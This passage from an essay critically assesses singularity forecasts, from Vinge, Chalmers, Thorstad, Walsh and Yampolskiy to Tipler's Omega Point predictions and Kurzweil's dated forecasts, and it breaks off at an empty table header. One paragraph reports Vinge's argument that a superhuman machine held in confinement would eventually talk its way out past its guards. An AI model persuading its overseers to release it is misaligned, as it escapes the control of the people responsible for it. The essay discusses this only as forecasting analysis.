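Vinge was unusually specific about dates. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years, so Vinge named the years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." This is better than a moving horizon, but "surprised" is not a probability, so nobody can compute a Brier score from it. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), Vinge allowed for a "soft takeoff" that lasts years and whose beginning and end people might dispute. That makes the deadline harder to apply, because observers may still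 disagree at the end of 2030 about whether the transition has begun.

### Predictions from beyond the horizon

Taken literally, the claim that all models fail past the singularity rules out every description of life there, good or bad, including Vinge's own forecast that the human era will end shortly afterwards. Yet the last part of his essay describes the new era at some length. In this era, minds communicate far faster than speech allows, and they copy and merge parts of themselves. They can live as long as the universe lasts, but they have to keep growing, because a mind of fixed capacity would eventually repeat itself like a tape loop. Vinge cannot have good grounds for these details if nobody can model that world.

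A weaker claim is easier to defend: people can't predict a smarter machine's individual actions, but they can sometimes predict the outcome. A poor chess player can't predict Deep Blue's moves but can predict that it will win within the rules. Vinge reasons in the same way about confining a superhuman machine. If the machine thought a million times faster than its guards, a year of its thinking would take about half a minute of their time. He concludes that it would eventually talk its way out, and he doesn't need to know what it would say to reach that conclusion.

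Hutter likewise expects some general features of a post-singularity world to be predictable. If machines turn a fixed amount of matter into ever more efficient computers, people outside will soon be unable to follow what the minds inside are doing, but they could still measure some coarse statistical or thermodynamic properties. If the machines instead convert more and more matter, they cannot expand faster than light. These predictions rely on physical laws, which intelligence cannot change.

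A description of life after the singularity is supported only if it rests on something that would still hold then, such as a physical law or a stated assumption about the machines' goals. This implies much less change than Vinge's phrase "a new reality rules", since some of the old regularities would continue. The limit on prediction doesn't apply to the years before the singularity, so people can test claims about those years in the ordinary way.

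### Vinge's signs and the record to 2026

Vinge expected the software to involve many false starts, so he thought human-level machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain. This looks right. Hutter cites estimates that the brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. The fastest supercomputers passed the lower figure in 2008 and the higher one in 2011, and it took roughly another decade for AI systems to converse and write programs well. The estimates are shaky, though. Vinge reports that a minority at a 1992 workshop thought single neurons might compute so much that the computers of the day were ten orders of magnitude short of the brain's power.

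Vinge's forecast about work has only partly come true. He wrote that automation would take over higher and higher level jobs until "true" technological unemployment arrived. By 2026 AI systems were doing much of the programming at the companies that build them and a growing share of other professional work, but unemployment in the United States was still low.

Vinge also expected radical ideas to become commonplace ever faster. He estimated that this took decades when he began writing and about eighteen months by 1993, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. Nobody can test this prediction without a way to measure the delay. The notion of the singularity has itself become commonplace, as he expected, but its popularity doesn't show that it is true.

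Vinge's most useful sign is one that would have counted against his prediction. He wrote that if the singularity was not coming, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work. The world would have very powerful computers in which nothing ever "woke up". He returned to this possibility in a 2007 talk and called it the Age of Failed Dreams. According to a summary by the Long Now Foundation (2007), its main cause would be software repeatedly failing to keep pace with hardware.

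The speed of individual processors did level off in about 2005, but the cause was heat, and manufacturers kept increasing total computing power by running more processors in parallel. Software caught up during the 2010s, when neural networks began to learn from data what programmers had been unable to write by hand. The Age of Failed Dreams is a poor description of AI in 2026, though it was a reasonable one in 2007.

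Vinge's prediction that machine intelligence would arrive has therefore held up well, and his window has four years left. The signs are much weaker evidence about whether machine intelligence will lead to runaway improvement, because better hardware, automated professions and capable software would all appear even if companies improved AI steadily without strong feedback.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

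Chalmers tried to isolate the premise that produces the intelligence explosion. He labelled the three levels in his argument AI (at least as intelligent as an average person), AI+ (more intelligent than the most intelligent person) and AI++ (far more intelligent still). A commentator complained in a piece published by IEET that Chalmers had refused to define these terms in a talk. His paper does define them, but only by comparison, and it assumes a scale of intelligence without providing one.

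One of Chalmers's arguments for the step to human-level AI is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too. For the step from AI to AI+, he relies on "extendible" methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Today's AI came from machine learning, so this step looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

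The step from AI+ to AI++ needs what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. Chalmers also considers gains that start at the same 10 per cent but halve each time, to 5 per cent, then 2.5 and so on. Even after infinitely many generations, intelligence would then never be more than about 21 per cent above the starting point.

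Chalmers knew that relying on a single quantity called intelligence was a weakness, so he also gave a version of the argument without it. This version requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. The explosion could fail if no ability amplifies itself, if programming improves but science and other abilities don't, or if people or machines never use the ability. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people or machines would decide not to go ahead. This version is easier to test because researchers can measure programming ability more directly than intelligence.

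### Thorstad's objection to the growth assumptions

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He objects only to the assumption that their intelligence will then grow fast enough for long enough to produce a singularity. Building very capable machines would therefore not be enough to refute him.

Thorstad's first reason is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, it yielded less than one. Problems would still get harder if machines replaced human researchers, but AI might add research effort quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty. Economists have tried to estimate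 the ratio between these two rates.

If AI makes 90 per cent of a process instantaneous and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. If it makes 99 per cent instantaneous, the process becomes a hundred times faster. The overall speedup in AI research therefore depends more on the share of the work that is hard to automate, such as waiting for experiments or building chip factories, than on how capable the machines are at everything else.

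Physical limits also slow growth well before they stop it. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom and that new chip factories cost billions of dollars. Chalmers and Hutter accept that limits exist but think human brains and present computers are far from reaching them. They are probably right that there is room for growth, but this does not show how fast it will happen.

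Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains. Part of this result comes from the units, because chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which a steady rise in points means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

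Thorstad invited his opponents to supply a measure that does grow exponentially, and said that nobody had. The time horizon is now a good candidate. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that an AI system completes half the time, and it has grown exponentially for years. This weakens Thorstad's claim about performance, but spending and computing power also grew exponentially over the same period, so the trend does not show that AI improves in proportion to what people put into it.

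Thorstad is most convincing when he criticizes his opponents' evidence. Chalmers defends proportionality by pointing out that a small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person led to the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many people may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

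The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a more explicit model in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Intelligence I grows at a rate equal to the design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each further unit of improvement. If effort is proportional to I and recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which gives

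dI/dt ∝ I²

This is the equation that von Foerster used for population, with k equal to 1. Bostrom supported the assumption with Moore's law, supposing that computing capacity had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort. But Thorstad points out that the productivity of semiconductor research fell steeply, so later doublings took much more effort. Recalcitrance therefore rose, and the historical record is evidence against an intelligence explosion.

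In a 2022 working paper, Thorstad called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible". In the published version, he calls them "undersupported", which fits his evidence better. Weak arguments for rapid growth are a reason to withhold belief in it, but they don't show that it won't happen.

### Walsh's six objections and Yampolskiy's replies

Walsh accepted in 2016 that machines would become superhuman, probably in 30 or 40 years, but argued that this would not lead to runaway growth in intelligence. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had published a very similar list of obstacles in 2015. Yampolskiy (2017) answered both lists in *The Singularity May Be Near* and concluded that a singularity was more likely than Walsh thought. The last column of the table gives an assessment in light of AI progress in 2025 and 2026.

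| Walsh's objection | Yampolskiy's reply | After 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed is not intelligence: a faster-thinking dog still can't play chess | With thousands of years of training, a dog might learn | Weakened: AI models solve harder problems when they reason for longer |
| Human intelligence is not a special tipping point | Human-level minds match universal computers, which are special | Stands: AI passed people in different fields at different times |
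| Skill at a task is not skill at improving one's own intelligence | A machine better at everything would be better at AI research | Weakened most: AI now does part of AI research |
| Returns diminish | Some shrinking gains still add up to infinity | Stands |
| Intelligence may have limits | The limits may be too far away to matter | Stands, with no sign that the limits are close |
| Some problems defeat any computer | Superintelligence doesn't require solving them | Stands, but matters little |

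Yampolskiy called the distinction between doing a task and improving oneself probably the strongest of the six objections. Walsh supported it by observing in 2016 that deep learning had become much better at recognising speech but had not improved deep learning itself, and that people had worked hard for every advance in the algorithms. This was accurate then but is now out of date. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system built on its Gemini models, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent by finding faster code for a calculation used in training. AI systems have since taken on a growing share of research at the leading companies.

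Good had in mind something more than faster calculation. Yampolskiy counts a system as recursively self-improving only if it gets better at improving itself, not if it merely gets more computing power. The progress of 2025 and 2026 shows that AI can contribute to AI research, but not yet whether each contribution makes the next one larger.

Yampolskiy's answer on diminishing returns is mathematically correct but a weak defence, because an intelligence explosion needs gains that shrink much more slowly than those in his example. He points out that 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit although its terms shrink. If the gains in Chalmers's example follow the same pattern (10 per cent, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), intelligence has no ceiling, but it takes about 620 generations to double. A hundredfold increase takes roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ generations, over a hundred times the number of seconds since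 the Big Bang.

His reply about the human level has a different problem, which is that universality can't be the tipping point. An ordinary laptop is also a universal computer if one ignores its memory limits, and laptops did not start an intelligence explosion. The recent record also supports Walsh. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but they are still unreliable at some tasks that most people can do, so there was no single moment when they reached the human level and took off.

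### What the argument can establish without measurements

Good tied the argument to a date before 2000, Yudkowsky to 2021, and Vinge to 2030 at the latest, while Chalmers said only "within centuries". Two of these dates have passed without an intelligence explosion. This counts against the forecasters' estimates of when the first machine would arrive, but not against the premises about what happens next, which don't depend on the date.

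Good and his successors established that an intelligence explosion is possible, in the sense that nothing we know rules it out. The argument is valid once someone adds the missing premises, and critics such as Thorstad and Walsh do not claim to have proved those premises false. But a possible event can have almost any probability, and definitions can't narrow the range. Two forecasters can accept every step of Chalmers's argument and still disagree completely about the outcome if one expects gains of 10 per cent to continue and the other expects them to halve.

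The argument is more useful as a guide to what people should measure. They should measure how much each generation of AI improves on the last when research effort is held fixed, how much of the work still waits for people, experiments or factories, and how long each generation takes. The time matters because steady gains of 10 per cent every two years would look like ordinary technological progress, and the hundredfold increase would take 98 years. Good could not measure any of this in 1965, when no machine could do AI research.

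## Tipler's Omega Point and its failed predictions in physics

The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler took an infinity literally, whereas Solomonoff and Roodman took the infinities in their equations as a sign that the equations would fail before that point. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), Tipler argued that intelligent life will take control of the whole universe as it collapses, gain unlimited computing power before the end, and recreate everyone who has ever lived. He called the end state the Omega Point, a term borrowed from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.

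Tipler wanted the theory to count as ordinary physics. He had already called it falsifiable in *The Omega Point as Eschaton* (1989), and the book lists six "testable predictions", some with numbers and margins of error.

### Infinite computation in a finite time

Tipler defined life as a kind of information processing, so a suitable computer counts as alive. On his definition, life lasts forever if it processes infinitely many bits before time ends and its memory grows without limit. He required growing memory because, as Vinge also argued, a mind of fixed capacity would eventually repeat itself. The number of years left doesn't matter, because if thinking speeds up fast enough, a universe with a finite future can contain infinitely many thoughts, just as infinitely many doublings fit into four years in Solomonoff's example.

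Energy sets the limit. Storing a bit irreversibly takes a minimum amount of energy, which is proportional to the temperature T. If life has power P available, it can store infinitely many bits only if

∫ (P/T) dt = ∞

where the integral runs from now to the end of time. Suppose P/T rises in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the time left. Each halving of the time left then yields the same number of bits, and there are infinitely many halvings. If P/T rises only as 1/√τ, the total is finite and life ends.

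Tipler thought that life could not meet his conditions in a universe that expands forever, because its parts would drift too far apart to communicate. He therefore needed a closed universe, which has a finite volume, that stops expanding and collapses to a point of infinite density and temperature. Each bit requires more energy as the temperature rises. But nearly all closed universes collapse unevenly, shrinking faster in one direction than in the others. Radiation becomes hotter along the short direction, and life could run on the temperature difference, much as a steam engine does. This energy comes from the collapse and grows without limit.

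Communication is harder to maintain because, in most collapses, light no longer has time to cross from one region to another, and event horizons permanently cut regions off from each other. Light can circle the universe in the shrinking direction if the universe's size in that direction falls about 70-fold. The physicist Charles Misner had described a universe that shrinks along one axis, becomes round again, then shrinks along a second axis and a third. If this cycle repeats infinitely many times, every region stays in contact with every other, and in the mathematics all histories end at a single boundary point, the Omega Point.

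Misner had proposed the cycle for the beginning of the universe and dropped it because it was very unlikely to happen by chance. Tipler argued that life would make it happen. The collapse is chaotic, so small pushes at the right moments have very large effects. Life would have to push everywhere, so it would have to fill the entire universe soon after the expansion stops.

### Which steps are physics and which are assumptions

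General relativity allows universes of this kind, and the energy needed to store a bit follows from standard thermodynamics. The physicist David Deutsch defended this much in a chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*. The chapter appears online with Tipler's replies as *Famous Physicist Defends the Physics of OPT* (1997). But the fact that general relativity allows such universes doesn't show that ours is one of them, or that anything could keep computing inside it.

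The cosmologist George Ellis reviewed Tipler's book for *Nature* in 1994 and called it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience". The philosopher Graham Oppy quotes the review in *Colonising the Galaxies*, including its main physical objection that the rising temperature would break up molecules, then atoms, then nuclei, and leave nothing that could store complex information reliably. Tipler had proposed storing it in waves that fill the whole universe. Deutsch thought storage would require exotic states of particles and gravity, and admitted that without a quantum theory of gravity, nobody can say whether these exist. Ellis's objection may not be fatal, but known physics provides no way to store the information.

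Ellis and D. H. Coule later argued that the amount of information a universe can hold must fall to zero as its size does. Tipler replied in *Genesis* that this limit applies only where there are event horizons. Otherwise, he argued, the collapse would violate the second law of thermodynamics at energies where physicists still expect the law to hold.

The resurrection needs further assumptions. Quantum mechanics limits the number of different states a region of given size and energy can be in. Tipler (2007), in *Feynman-Weinberg Quantum Gravity and the Extended Standard Model*, puts this limit at 10 to the power 10¹²³ for the visible universe. Because this number is finite, a computer with unlimited capacity could run every possible history of the visible universe, and everyone who ever lived would appear in one of them, even if the computer had no records of the dead.

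The simulation would be a resurrection only if an exact simulation of a person is that person. Oppy denies this because he thinks a perfect representation of a person is still only a representation. Many philosophers would disagree with him. The dispute is about personal identity, so measurements in cosmology are not relevant to it.

Tipler's argument also requires that the minds of the far future want to run the simulations. Deutsch compares Tipler to a medieval master builder who foresees modern engineering and concludes that there will be mile-high cathedrals by the year 2000. The builder would be right that people could build them, but wrong to assume that they would want to. In *tipler page*, Anders Sandberg finds it just as easy to imagine an Omega Point whose sole purpose is to survive.

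Deutsch defended the physics and treated the resurrection as informed speculation. His argument starts from what he calls the Turing principle, which holds that a universal computer, able to simulate any physically possible environment, is physically possible. Such a machine needs unlimited memory and unlimited steps. Only an Omega Point seems to provide them, so Deutsch concluded that our universe must end in one. He wrote that the theory deserved to be "the prevailing theory of the future of spacetime" as long as no experiment or argument had refuted it, a condition Tipler omits when he quotes the praise on his home page.

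The obvious objection to the strong form of the Turing principle is that people have only ever tested finite computers. Deutsch answered that every scientific theory goes beyond the finite evidence for it, and that no rival theory of computation specifies where universality stops. That reply is fair, but Deutsch also used the principle to infer that the universe will collapse. If astronomers find that it will not, their finding is evidence against the principle.

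### The six predictions and what happened to them

Tipler obtained his predictions by assuming that life survives to the end of the universe and working out what must already be true for it to do so. The best example is his prediction of the Higgs boson's mass. In his scenario, as the universe collapses and heats up, life must move its information out of molecules and into waves, which first requires sending signals around the universe several times. To have time for this, life must slow the collapse. Tipler thought it could do so by manipulating the Higgs field, which gives particles their mass, and that this would work best if the Higgs boson were as heavy as it could be without making empty space unstable. He calculated a mass of 220 GeV, roughly 235 times that of a proton.

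The table lists all six predictions with the results. The Hubble constant is the present rate of expansion, in kilometres per second per megaparsec (about 3.26 million light years). The critical density is the density at which space is exactly flat, and a closed universe is denser than that.

| Printed prediction | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The universe is closed | Space is too nearly flat to tell, and the expansion is accelerating | Shape undecided, no sign of collapse |
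| 2. It ends in a single boundary point | Nobody can observe this | Untestable (Tipler added a question mark) |
| 3. The density of particle states grows without limit, but no faster than the cube of the energy | Concerns energies far beyond any experiment | Open |
| 4. The top quark has a mass of 185 ± 20 GeV | About 173 GeV | Correct |
| 4. The Higgs boson has a mass of 220 ± 20 GeV | About 125 GeV | Wrong |
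| 5. Density is slightly above critical | Critical to within about 1 per cent | Undecided |
| 5. The Hubble constant is at most 45 | About 70 | Wrong |
| 6. Density variations have nearly equal strength on all scales, and the background radiation varies by less than 6 parts in 100,000 | Close to this pattern, with variations of about 1 part in 100,000 | Roughly correct |

Tipler successfully predicted the mass of the top quark in February 1992. A 1998 forum post titled *The Physics of Immortality* credits him with the prediction and notes that Fermilab found the particle at 180 ± 13 GeV in March 1995. The prediction was only moderately risky, though. By Tipler's own account, experiments had confined the mass to between about 110 and 200 GeV by September 1992, and his range covered nearly 40 per cent of that interval.

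The sixth prediction gives the theory even less support. Astronomers had measured the variations in the background radiation before the book came out, and Tipler compares his limit with their figure. He also says that inflation, the leading theory of the early universe, predicts the same pattern, so the result isn't evidence for one theory over the other.

The theory failed its clearest test, the mass of the Higgs boson. According to the mathematical physicist Peter Woit's blog, Not Even Wrong, signs of a particle at 125 or 126 GeV were public by December 2011, and CERN announced the discovery on 4 July 2012. The prediction missed by 95 GeV, almost five times its stated margin. The economist Steven Landsburg, who admired the book, anticipated the result in *This Particular God, at Least, Appears to Be Dead* (The Big Questions, 2011). He argued that readers should see the failure as a triumph,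 because science advances through predictions precise enough to be wrong.

A more serious problem for the theory emerged in 1998, when two teams of astronomers measuring distant exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. In *The Beginning and the End* (2013), the philosopher Clément Vidal writes that this discovery refutes the theory's core assumption that the universe will eventually collapse. The first printed prediction technically survives, because a closed universe can still expand forever if it contains enough dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration. But Tipler's theory needs the collapse to supply energy and keep every region of the universe in contact.

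### The revisions

Tipler later changed his argument for the Omega Point. In 1994 he had postulated that life survives, but in the 2001 paper *The Ultimate Future of the Universe* he claimed to derive this from known physical laws. Stephen Hawking had calculated that black holes, given enough time, evaporate and destroy the information inside them. The quantum-mechanical principle of unitarity forbids the destruction of information. Tipler concluded that the universe must end before its black holes evaporate, so the acceleration of its expansion must stop and the universe must collapse. He argued that a collapse without event horizons has essentially no chance of happening unguided, so life must exist to guide it.

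Tipler's paper *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007) mentions that the astronomer Martin Rees objected to this argument because many physicists, including Rees, do not accept Hawking's proof. If the information escapes in some other way, the argument doesn't establish anything about a collapse. The last step is also strange, because physicists usually start to doubt a theory when it requires something with almost no chance of happening. The physicist Krauss, reviewing Tipler's next book, *The Physics of Christianity*, mocked him for turning the nearly impossible into the nearly certain.

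The 2001 paper also uses a Hubble constant of 70, without mentioning that the book had required 45 or less. In Giulio Prisco's *Interview with Frank J. Tipler* (2002), Tipler agreed that endless acceleration of the universe's expansion would refute the theory, but said that life, as it spread, would cancel the acceleration. He also told Prisco that better calculations put the Higgs boson at 190 ± 20 GeV. This correction was legitimate and came ten years before the particle's discovery, but the new value was still too high by more than three times its stated margin of error.

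The 2007 paper explains how life would stop the acceleration. Nuclear fusion in the Sun releases only 0.7 per cent of the energy in hydrogen. Tipler predicts that our descendants will learn to release all of it by reversing the process that created matter in the early universe. He also argues that the excess of matter over antimatter causes the acceleration, so burning the matter for fuel would end it. But they would have to remove matter everywhere, and the acceleration prevents them from travelling beyond about 10 billion light years. Tipler therefore added other civilisations, roughly one in each region of that size, which must all do the same.

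In that paper, Tipler admits that he had predicted acceleration only during the collapse and should have realised it could happen during the expansion. On John Horgan's website, he later called himself stupid for the assumption behind the 1994 version and repeated his claim that he could now prove the theory from the laws of physics.

Some of the revised theory's predictions are risky. Tipler proposes that the cosmic background radiation is not ordinary electromagnetic radiation, and calculates that 39 per cent more of it would then pass through a graphite filter 29 nanometres thick. He also predicts that space probes will find cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic microbes, wherever the solar system has or has had liquid water. Lakatos would count such predictions in a patched theory's favour only if some of them came true. Tipler supports the theory mostly with puzzles that astronomers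 already knew about, such as cosmic rays with more energy than they should have after travelling so far.

Neither prediction tests whether life will stop the acceleration. The filter could confirm Tipler's view of the background radiation even if life dies out next century. In 1994, measurements of the expansion could count against a future collapse, and in 1998 they did. The revised theory adds tests of side issues, but measurements of the expansion can no longer count against its main claim, because Tipler can always say that life has not yet had time to act.

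### What a successful prediction would have supported

If CERN had found the Higgs boson at 220 GeV, the result would have supported, at most, Tipler's account of how life might slow a collapse, and other theories could have allowed the same mass. It would not have been evidence that anyone will rise from the dead, because a particle's mass doesn't depend on what future minds decide to simulate. Tipler's equations and numerical predictions made parts of his theory testable, but the most precise of them failed. Even if every prediction had been correct, the resurrection would have remained almost as speculative as before.

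In a passage of the book that Oppy quotes, Tipler calls himself an atheist who does "not even believe in the Omega Point", because nothing yet supported it except its theoretical beauty. But the publisher's full-page advertisement in the *New York Times Book Review* described the theory as surely "the most dramatic scientific proof of all time", according to Science Musings' *Resurrected bliss, and physics too?* (1994).

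## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and his dated forecasts

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil has published hundreds of dated forecasts since the 1980s, which gives him a longer record to check than almost anyone else who predicts a singularity. He bases them on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which he applied to biological evolution as well as technology. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* stated that as an evolving system becomes more ordered, the interval between its important events gets shorter. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) proposed a mechanism in which each stage of an evolutionary process supplies the tools for the next, so the process speeds up. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also invest more in it, so the growth rate itself increases. Any single method follows an S-shaped curve and reaches its limits, but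 engineers then find another and overall growth continues.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil used the law to support forecasts of human-level AI in 2029 and a singularity in 2045. By then the law covered three claims of very different quality: a measured trend in how much computation a dollar buys, a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, and an extrapolation to those dates. Good evidence about the price of computing does little to support the chart or the dates.

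### Computation per dollar

For the 2001 essay, Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The machines used five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and Moore's law describes only the last. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. Kurzweil called this double-exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

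His model links computing power per dollar, V, to knowledge of how to build computers, W. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that better computers help people add to W. These two assumptions give ordinary exponential growth. To get the second exponential, he added spending on computation, N, which grows exponentially on its own:

dW/dt = c × N × V

W then grows as the exponential of an exponential, which is very fast but finite at every date. In "The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited", an appendix to his 2005 book, Kurzweil also considered dW/dt = W², the equation that gave von Foerster an infinite population. He rejected it because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because the data fitted a double exponential. His equations therefore give no date at which W becomes infinite, and he uses "singularity" to mean a period in which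 technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, and in which growth looks vertical to people who have not enhanced their minds.

The double exponential is a risky prediction because it requires doubling times to keep falling. In Kurzweil's fitted formula, they fall from about 14 months in 2000 to 11 months in 2023, and $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his 2005 estimate for a human brain, by around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, which went on sale in October 2022 for $1,599 (a little over $900 in 2000 dollars), provides a rough check. It performs about 83 trillion calculations per second in ordinary arithmetic and about 660 trillion in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks can use. The forecast was therefore too high by a factor of between 15 and 120.

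Starting from the formula's value for 2000, the card represents 15 to 18 doublings in nearly 23 years, or one every 15 to 18 months. A single card can't settle the matter, but it suggests that exponential growth continued while the doubling time stopped shrinking. The error affects the dates less than one might expect, because the formula predicted the card's performance for between 2016 and 2019, only about three to seven years too early.

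### The milestone chart

Kurzweil's claim that all evolution accelerates rests mainly on a chart of important events. It plots the number of years from each event to the next against how many years ago the event happened. Both axes are logarithmic, so each gridline marks ten times as many years as the one before. The intervals range from two billion years between the first life and complex cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the web. The points lie close to a straight line, which Kurzweil reads as continual acceleration.

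People can produce the same line from events that do not accelerate. Suppose one important thing has happened in a village every year for a thousand years. A villager who remembers recent events best lists ten events, from 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 years ago. The gaps between them are 256 years, then 128, then 64, down to a single year. Each gap is half the age of the event that starts it, so the points form a straight line on logarithmic axes. A villager who made such a list in 1700 would have drawn the same line, with the events crowding together just before 1700.

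Logarithmic axes hide discrepancies. On a chart that covers ten powers of ten, getting an event's age wrong by a factor of two moves it by only 3 per cent of the chart's width. The gap after an event also cannot be longer than the event's age, because the next event has already happened too. This keeps every point below a diagonal and makes any long list look more like a trend. But the axes alone do not create the line, since the full list of a thousand events, spaced one year apart, would plot as a flat line. On the blog The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly made Walsh's point about logarithmic scales against Kurzweil's exponential charts.

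Kurzweil replied that the line does not depend on his choice of events. He plotted fifteen lists together, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists disagreed about dates and which events to include, which made the line thicker but didn't change the trend. This is a fair answer to the charge that Kurzweil picked events to suit his theory, but the problem of memory remains, because everyone who compiled a list was looking back from roughly the same moment.

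The fifteen lists were also weaker evidence than they appear. The physicist Theodore Modis had collected them for his own research, and in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) he admits that only twelve were independent. One consisted of his own guesses, and another came without dates, so he supplied them. Some of the data came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. Modis also suggests, as devil's advocate, that fading memory might explain the whole pattern.

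Modis mainly argues that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever, so an apparent exponential is the early part of an S-curve. He condensed 302 events from the lists into 28 milestones and assumed they were equally important, so a shorter wait for the next milestone meant faster change. An exponential and an S-curve fitted the past milestones almost equally well but gave very different dates for future ones.

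| Next milestones | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

Under the exponential fit, a new milestone would arrive every six days by 2022, and total change would become infinite within another year. Modis later reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the three milestones due by 2018 had appeared. Events as important as the internet did not occur every six days in 2022, so that version of the exponential is wrong. The earlier dates are harder to judge because Modis has no rule that excludes candidates such as the smartphone for 2009 and deep learning for 2015.

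Modis's own forecasts have also been inaccurate. In 2012 he wrote that internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72 per cent of the population, and that outside America and the European Union it would level off at 33 per cent within ten years. More than 90 per cent of Americans now use the internet, as do more than two thirds of the world's people. He also argued that a quantity at the "knee" of its curve, where Kurzweil placed information technology in 2005, can grow only by a further factor of 7 to 14. Computing per dollar has since grown more than a hundredfold. Modis is right, though, that an exponential curve has no knee, because the apparent bend moves when the vertical scale changes.

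I trust neither curve, because 28 points are far too few to support a fit that runs from the Big Bang to the web and then beyond the next milestone. Modis's S-curve also has change in the universe peaking in the mid-1990s, when the baby boomers were in middle age, and puts the end of the universe about 15 billion years away.

### How Kurzweil reached 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil based his date for human-level AI on separate forecasts for hardware and software. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, to estimate that a brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach this level by 2010 and personal computers by about 2020. For the software, he relied mainly on brain scanning. He thought that its resolution was doubling every year and that researchers would have working models of the whole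 brain by the mid-2020s. He predicted that computers would then pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation. The essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes a broader version of the forecast, in which an AI by 2029 can "do everything that any human being can do".

Kurzweil chose 2045 because he expected the machines built around then to be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. The law provides no basis for using a billion as the threshold. He expected machines to equal the combined capacity of human brains in the early 2030s, so using that threshold would have moved the singularity more than a decade earlier. Even if computing power in 2045 matched the forecast exactly, measuring it would not show whether a singularity had happened.

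Some of his other statements cannot be checked even in principle. He wrote in 2005 that the world would make as much progress by 2014 as in the entire twentieth century, and the same amount again in the seven years after that. The forecast has dates, but nobody has a unit for measuring progress in general.

### The gradings for 2009 and 2019

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* gave separate forecasts for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) graded the 2009 forecasts himself. Of 147 predictions, he marked 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. He combined the first two groups to reach 127, or 86 per cent. He was still quoting that figure in Fortune (2017), and named self-driving cars as a miss.

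The arithmetic is right, but Kurzweil counts a prediction as "essentially correct" if it had not come true by the end of 2009 but looked likely to within a year or two. He defends this by saying that he made his predictions by decade and that his critics thought he was wrong by decades or centuries. Without the 12 "essentially correct" predictions, his score is 78 per cent. The total also depends on how one divides the text into predictions. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports another self-assessment, of 108 predictions from the same book, which rates 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94 per cent in total.

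Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studied AI forecasting, organised an independent grading of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009. He divided them into 172 statements and asked volunteers to mark each on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Nine people graded the statements for him directly, and a group on the volunteering site Youtopia graded them separately. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports the results. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 forecasts, with 34 volunteers making 3,078 assessments of 105 statements.

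| Forecasts for | Graders | Statements | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
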